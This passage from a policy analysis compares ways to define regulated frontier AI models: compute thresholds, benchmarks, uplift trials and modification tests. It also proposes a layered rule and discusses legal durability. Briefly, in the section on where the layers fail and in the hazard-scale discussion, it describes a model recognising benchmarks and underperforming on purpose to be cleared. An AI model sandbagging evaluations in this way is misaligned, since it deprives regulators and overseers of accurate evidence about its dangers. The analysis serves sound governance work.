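None of the large trials tested the models that people use at the end of 2026. The biology studies from February 2026 tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, and the newest model listed for the cyber trial, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. The trials' findings are still useful as a baseline and as evidence about how novices work with AI, but a developer can't cite them to show that a current model is safe.

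Models have since improved at some of these tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, working without a human partner, scored perfectly in every run of the DNA design task on which novices with models scored 77.8 percent. Models did worse when a task had no published method and called for some creativity. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer errors with genetic sequences, one of the main weaknesses that held back their participants. Better answers on a computer do not guarantee better laboratory work, but they remove one reason for the earlier result.

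Anthropic's judgements have changed accordingly. The mid-2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Both judgements draw on many kinds of evidence, not a single trial. An outside group, MCNAIR, reviewed the decision on new weapons and found that it rested mostly on tests with people, in which the model showed poor strategic judgement and gave badly calibrated advice.

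Large trials take too long to run before every model release. During the Active Site trial, companies launched four new frontier models. According to METR, four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. Building a major biology benchmark costs a comparable amount, which METR estimates at $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another widely used set. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model at little cost, but many benchmarks stop being informative within months. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so researchers can add another model fairly cheaply once they have recruited participants.

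METR's article proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from any one company's releases, and using benchmarks in between. Each trial would show how far the current benchmark scores could be trusted. Trials with experts would be harder to organise, because suitable people are scarce and success at original research is hard to define. The article therefore recommends starting pilots now. It also advises companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows they need them. The proposal would not suit open-weight models, because it assumes a developer can still tighten those safeguards if the next trial shows greater risk.

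## Which criterion suits which regulatory task

Uplift trials come closest to measuring the harm that lawmakers worry about, but they are slow and expensive. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance but is a poor indicator of what a model can do in any given hazardous field. The table compares the four criteria on the six qualities of a good definition.

| Quality | Training compute | Benchmark scores | Uplift | Ease of modification |
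|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Weakly, because better algorithms and distillation give the same ability for less compute | Moderately, because a low score is informative but many high scorers are harmless | Closely for the people and task in the trial, but not for other users or for agents acting alone | Closely for open-weight models, less so for models whose developers control every change |
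| Can be applied early | Yes, before training | Only once a trained version exists | No, because a trial takes months and needs a finished model | After training but before release |
| Can be measured reliably | Yes, to within a factor of about two | Partly, because scores depend on elicitation | Poorly for moderate effects, which small trials miss | Partly, because results depend on the testers' skill and budget |
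| Is hard to game | Fairly, because less compute usually means a weaker model, though distillation is a way round | No, because a developer can train on the questions or train the model to fail | Fairly, if outsiders run the trial and choose the baseline | Fairly, if outsiders choose the team and the budget |
| Is cheap to apply | Yes, from the developer's own records | Yes, once somebody has built the test | No, because trials need many participants and months of work | Moderately, depending on the attacker the testers imitate |
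| Can be updated | The number is easy to change, but the right direction is disputed | Only with a supply of harder questions | The cut-off can stay, but new models need new trials | The budget is easy to change, but new techniques make old results obsolete |

### How the criteria classify three models

The criteria can disagree about the same model. Take three invented ones, of which the second and third are dangerous in biology:

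- The large model has 2 trillion parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Its developer removed hazardous biological material from the data and keeps the weights private.
- The distilled model has 30 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. It learned a great deal of biology from a teacher above 10²⁶, and its developer plans to publish the weights.
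- The biological model has 10 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens of biological sequences, which took 1.2 × 10²³ operations. It helps experts with design work but can't answer questions in English.

The test results in the next table are also invented. The benchmark is a written virology test on which experts average 22 percent.

| Criterion | Large model | Distilled model | Biological model |
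|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| Beats experts on the benchmark, safeguards on | Outside (12 percent) | Outside (5 percent, mostly refusals) | Outside (cannot take the test) |
| Beats experts on the benchmark, safeguards off | Outside (14 percent) | Covered (45 percent) | Outside (cannot take the test) |
| At least doubles novices' success rate | Outside (1.1 times) | Covered (2.2 times) | Outside (no change) |
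| Raises experts' success rate by at least 10 percentage points | Outside (2 points) | Outside (4 points) | Covered (15 points) |
| Beats experts on the benchmark after $100,000 of modification | Outside (18 percent) | Covered (50 percent) | Unclear, because connecting a chatbot may not count as modification |

The compute threshold misclassifies all three models when used as a test for biological danger, because it covers the large model, which is biologically harmless, and misses the two dangerous ones. But the mistake about the large model matters only if the law then requires biological safeguards. Removing biology from the training data does not limit the model's hacking ability, so the regulator still has good reason to want it tested. A compute threshold covers large models whatever dangers they pose, including dangers for which nobody has built a test.

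Missing the distilled model is probably the worst error, since its developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them. The biological model is the hardest to classify because only the trial with experts identifies it as dangerous, and such trials are the most difficult to run.

Executive Order 14110 would have handled the three models better than any single criterion in the table. Its interim thresholds covered the large model at 10²⁶ operations and the biological model at 10²³. The distilled model fell below both thresholds, but it fits the order's description of a dual-use foundation model because it has tens of billions of parameters and greatly helps non-experts. However, the reporting duty depended on the thresholds, so the distilled model's developer would not have had to report it.

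### Duties before training, at release and after a violation

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler recommend using crude measures of risk to trigger only light, reversible duties, and reserving burdensome or irreversible duties for measures that track risk more closely. They would use compute as a first filter, so that regulators know which large models exist and developers examine them properly. A developer might have to take some precautions based on compute alone, but could drop them if tests showed they were unnecessary.

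Regulators in other fields also start with simple filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and investigates more thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

This approach costs the developer of a harmless model little. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about prices. Notifying a regulator adds almost nothing to that, whereas blocking the model's release could waste the whole investment.

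A filter does nothing about the models it lets through. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they expect rules for other kinds of AI to address some of them. Such rules might cover the biological model, but the distilled model is harder to assign to another law because it is a general-purpose model, like the one it was distilled from.

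#### Before training

A duty that begins before training has to depend on facts the developer already knows, such as how much compute it will use, what kind of data it will train on and whether it will distil another model. A law could therefore have three triggers: a high compute threshold for general models, a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and distillation from a covered model. Each of the three invented models would meet one of these. Suitable duties at this stage include notifying the regulator, planning the tests and protecting the weights from theft during training.

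The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, would impose a much heavier duty. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), laboratories would need permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would define "advanced" and could adjust the threshold as the technology improved. Under a capability threshold, a company could not be sure before training whether it needed a permit, so it would have to apply for every run that might qualify. The secretary would therefore probably choose a compute threshold instead.

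#### At release

A decision about release can usually wait for test results, and it should, because wrongly blocking a model and wrongly releasing one both have serious consequences. Senate negotiators want the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Compute would be a poor basis for using that power, because it would lead the government to focus on the large model and overlook the other two.

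Testers can run benchmarks quickly, and a modification test can follow if the developer plans for it. Uplift trials are too slow to fit the same schedule, so a regulator would usually have to rely on a recent trial of similar models. How much evidence the regulator needs also depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. The developer of the distilled model can't reverse its release, so the modification test has to come before publication.

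Tests in each field should also determine which safeguards a model needs. A model that is good at hacking but poor at virology needs safeguards against cyber misuse, and regulators cannot tell that from its training compute. Companies already base safeguards on capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and lists, among their shared components, capability thresholds that call for new mitigations.

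#### Penalties

A penalty is fair only if the developer could have known that it was breaking the rule. Fines under the FRONTIER Act could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the sponsors' summary from Rep. Trahan's office. A developer that wrongly believed for 90 days that its model was exempt could owe $90 million for a single continuing violation. The developer could have checked in advance whether its model met a compute threshold, but it might not learn whether the model met an uplift threshold until researchers finished a trial months after the release.

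Lawmakers can still base duties on uplift if they tie penalties to conduct the developer controls. A law could fine a company for skipping a required test, hiding the results or ignoring an order to add safeguards. If a model passed the required tests but later turned out to help novices a great deal, the law would not fine the company, but it could require the company to act on the new evidence.

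Advance notice matters even more when the penalties are criminal. The Ban Superintelligence Act has an adjustable threshold and would punish the worst offenders with up to 20 years in prison. The secretary should therefore have to publish each new threshold and apply it only to training runs that start afterwards. Anthropic had no comparable warning of the June 2026 export controls on its Fable 5 model. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes those controls as the abrupt creation of a "de facto licensing regime".

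### Deriving a cut-off from acceptable risk

After choosing a criterion, the regulator must still decide how high to set the cut-off. Koessler and colleagues would start from a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Analysts would then trace how a model could contribute to that harm and estimate how capable it would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and developers test models against it without having to estimate the risk again each time.

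Koessler and colleagues argue that stating the acceptable risk first helps a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. It also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But risk estimates are unreliable, and a company has an incentive to produce low ones, so they want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and guide release decisions, but not to determine either alone.

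A small calculation shows both the value of the method and its limits. Suppose a society will accept at most one extra successful attack per century because of a model. Five groups attempt an attack each year, and each has a 1 percent chance of success without the model. The limit is then:

5 × (p₁ − p₀) ≤ 0.01, so p₁ − p₀ ≤ 0.002

The model would reach the limit by raising each group's chance from 1 to 1.2 percent. To detect that change reliably, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each arm of a trial, by the usual sample-size formula. If there were 50 groups a year, the permitted increase would be a tenth as large.

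Nobody could run that test, but the calculation can still help a regulator choose a cut-off. A rule covering only models that double the success rate would allow almost five extra attacks per century, about five times what the society had agreed to accept. The regulator might therefore choose a lower cut-off or require safeguards whenever tests could not rule out a substantial effect.

The acceptable level of risk is also a political choice. It depends on how people weigh harms against benefits, how much they would pay to reduce the risk, and how cautious they want to be when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to make this choice, but encourage companies to start experimenting now.

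### A capability definition that an agency maintains

The Center for Data Innovation wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to maintain a capability definition with advice from industry. It argues that covering too many models wastes money on compliance and also blurs the line between a few exceptional models and the many ordinary capable ones, so the special rules lose their focus. It also expects definitions in different jurisdictions to diverge unless Congress acts.

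A good capability definition would classify the three invented models better than compute does, but only if someone can measure the capabilities. Khan (2026), in a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the necessary evaluation methods and metrics do not yet exist. Khan was responding to OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), whose title the critique shares, but the objection applies equally to the Center's plan. If Congress ordered CAISI to write the definition before testers had agreed on methods, the agency would have to choose a method itself or write something as vague as "high levels of performance".

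The objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. Cyberattacks are relatively easy to score, so CAISI could write a usable definition for some cyber capabilities fairly soon. In biology, trials of similar models have given very different results for written and laboratory tasks, and there is no accepted way to combine those results. CAISI could begin with cyber capabilities and keep a compute threshold for everything else until the tests improve.

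*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, advises lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing its threshold. It also recommends that they be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold's value. On this view, much of Heim and Koessler's disagreement with the Center disappears, because a filter for notification and a test for safeguards have different purposes. The two sides still differ about small models. A compute filter would not require the distilled model's developer to test it, but a capability definition would, because the developer could not otherwise tell whether the law applies.

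### Keeping a definition up to date

A compute threshold for AI could go out of date in the same two ways that the American export controls on supercomputers did. If training runs just get larger, as ordinary computers got faster, an agency can raise the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. If distillation and longer reasoning mean that training compute no longer tracks ability, the unit itself becomes obsolete, as operations per second did, and the agency will need the power to adopt another measure.

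Congress can write the full definition into a statute or leave part of it to an agency. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that agencies usually have more technical expertise and can change their rules more easily, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. A law can combine the two, with a general description in the statute and a technical test that the agency revises.

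Agencies can still be slow. To amend a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them, publish the final version and wait 30 to 60 days. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. Models can approach the maximum score on benchmarks such as CyberGym in less than a year, so a cut-off could be out of date before the agency finished adopting it. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline.

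#### The effect of Loper Bright

An agency that updates a definition also has to defend it in court, and the Supreme Court made this harder in 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Federal courts previously had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule called *Chevron* deference. The Court abolished that rule, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means and follow the agency only as far as its reasoning persuades them.

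*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" and had defined the term loosely. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a court could compare the two readings and choose the one it thought more faithful to the statute.

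The words "high levels of performance" could cause the same trouble. If a statute used them and an agency announced that they meant at least 22 percent on a virology test, a developer whose model scored 25 percent could argue that its score was not high. The agency would be much safer if Congress expressly told it in the statute to define the phrase, which *Loper Bright* allows.

However, the assignment has to be broad enough. The power in the FRONTIER Act to raise the compute threshold would not help if compute stopped being a good measure.

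A very broad assignment is open to a different challenge under the *major questions doctrine*, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the hypothetical example of an agency that licenses models by compute for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a cheaper kind of AI. A sceptical court might decide that a general power to set "technical conditions" did not cover the new test. Congress could reduce this risk by naming the alternatives in the statute, including tests of dangerous ability and evidence of uplift, and by stating when the agency may switch to them.

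Some definitions need less updating because they depend on what regulators already know. The Toxic Substances Control Act has special rules for "new" chemicals, meaning any not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. An AI law could similarly cover models only until regulators understand their abilities. This would suit a duty to test and disclose, but it would be a bad basis for safeguards, because the law would stop covering a model once regulators understood it, even if they knew it was dangerous.

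State definitions could also diverge as legislators update them. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, but if California amends its own after its annual review, theirs would not automatically change. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, predicts that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### A layered rule

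A law can use each criterion at the stage where it works best. One version would have five steps:

1. Before training, the developer reports any general model that will exceed 10²⁵ operations, any model trained mainly on biological sequences that will exceed 10²³, and any model it will distil from a covered one. It also protects the weights and submits a testing plan.
2. After training, testers run benchmarks for each kind of danger with the safeguards off. If the developer plans to publish the weights, they also test a version that a skilled team has modified within a set budget.
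3. A low score clears the model for that danger for six months, after which testers repeat the benchmark with the latest tools.
4. Models without clearance go on to uplift tests with novices and experts, or to direct tests of what they can do as agents. Closed models also have a modification test if their developers let customers fine-tune them. The regulator can use a recent trial of a comparable model.
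5. The regulator decides which safeguards or release conditions each danger requires, gives written reasons and allows an appeal.

Open-weight models undergo the modification test in step 2 because a low score before modification should not be enough to clear them. Otherwise, a model that performed poorly on virology at release but improved quickly when modified would never reach step 4.

The rule handles the three invented models reasonably well. The developer reports the large model, its benchmark results clear it for biology, and testers concentrate on cyber. The distilled model falls under the rule through the distillation trigger and scores 45 percent, so its weights stay private until the regulator decides. The biological model can't take the written test. The law should treat this as a lack of evidence and require another test, which leads to a study with experts.

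#### Where the layers fail

Every filter that saves money can also let dangerous models through. Suppose developers train 1,000 models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. The compute and data triggers select 16 of the dangerous models and 84 of the harmless ones. Of those selected, the benchmarks clear 5 percent of the dangerous models and 50 percent of the harmless ones. The final tests then flag 80 percent of the remaining dangerous models and 10 percent of the remaining harmless ones.

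| Stage | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 20 | 980 |
| Selected by the first filter | 16 | 84 |
| Not cleared by benchmarks | 15.2 | 42 |
| Flagged by the final tests | 12.2 | 4.2 |

The layers reduce the number of models that need expensive tests from 1,000 to about 57, and few harmless models end up restricted. But the rule misses almost eight of the 20 dangerous models. The first filter misses four, the benchmarks about one and the final tests three.

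The regulator could catch some of the last three dangerous models if the law required the developer to show that uplift was small, because an inconclusive trial would no longer exempt a model from restriction. Suppose the final stage then flagged 95 percent of the remaining dangerous models and 40 percent of the harmless ones. The rule would find 14.4 dangerous models instead of 12.2, but it would also restrict about 17 harmless models instead of four. That is probably worthwhile if the restriction is a temporary safeguard, but much less so if it is a ban.

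To cover the four models that the first filter misses, the regulator could have the power to require testing of any model when it has specific evidence of danger, much as the European Commission can designate models below its compute threshold. To keep the rule foreseeable, the developer's duties should begin when it receives the regulator's notice. This power still would not help with a small open-weight model that attracted attention only after release.

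The layers can also share a weakness. If a model recognises benchmarks and underperforms on them, the screen clears it and it never reaches the more realistic tests. Sending a random tenth of the cleared models to the final stage would add only about four tests a year in this example. With so few tests, the regulator would seldom find a particular dangerous model, but over several years it could discover that the screen was failing badly.

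Cost is the remaining problem. At the Active Site trial's price of $1.9 million, separate trials for 57 models would cost about $108 million a year. Shared trials would cost far less. Public funding would prevent the distillation trigger from ruining small companies and give developers less influence over the people who test their models.

### A common hazard scale

A single threshold can impose very different duties on two almost identical models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal that circulated in November, would replace the threshold with a graded scale. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test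 it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

The proposal is based on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. As in bank and nuclear regulation, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would check during development whether safeguards matched each model's risk. The proposal limits their work to national security and excludes content moderation and business decisions.

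Graded levels would suit the last step of a layered rule, where the regulator matches safeguards to the danger. They would also make a classification mistake less serious, because placing a model one level too high would add some precautions without necessarily stopping its release.

But the proposal does not specify which measurements would place a model at a given level, and a scale with five levels needs four cut-offs instead of one. If the agencies used a 322-question virology test and made each level 10 percentage points wide, every model scoring between 30 and 70 percent would be within the margin of error of a boundary, because the 95 percent margin of error for those scores is at least 5 points either way. Broader levels and several kinds of evidence would help, but the scale would depend more on the agencies' judgement.

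The comparison with nuclear materials and pathogens is also imperfect. A quantity of nuclear material does not become more hazardous when somebody writes new software, but an unchanged AI model can, so the agencies would have to reassess models already in use. Six months might be enough to publish provisional levels from existing tests, but not to run new trials with people.

The examiners would help most with problems that outsiders find hard to detect, such as weak elicitation or a model trained to do badly on tests. However, the proposal would place them only at companies with the most advanced models. They would see the large model but could miss the distilled and biological ones, so the government would still need the other triggers to find those.

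The proposal's penalties are more promising. Companies could face civil liability for harm caused by their AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions if they knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented what their systems could do. Congress could apply the same standard to commercial models. A developer that concealed known risks would then be liable for the resulting harm, even if experts still disagreed about how dangerous the model was.
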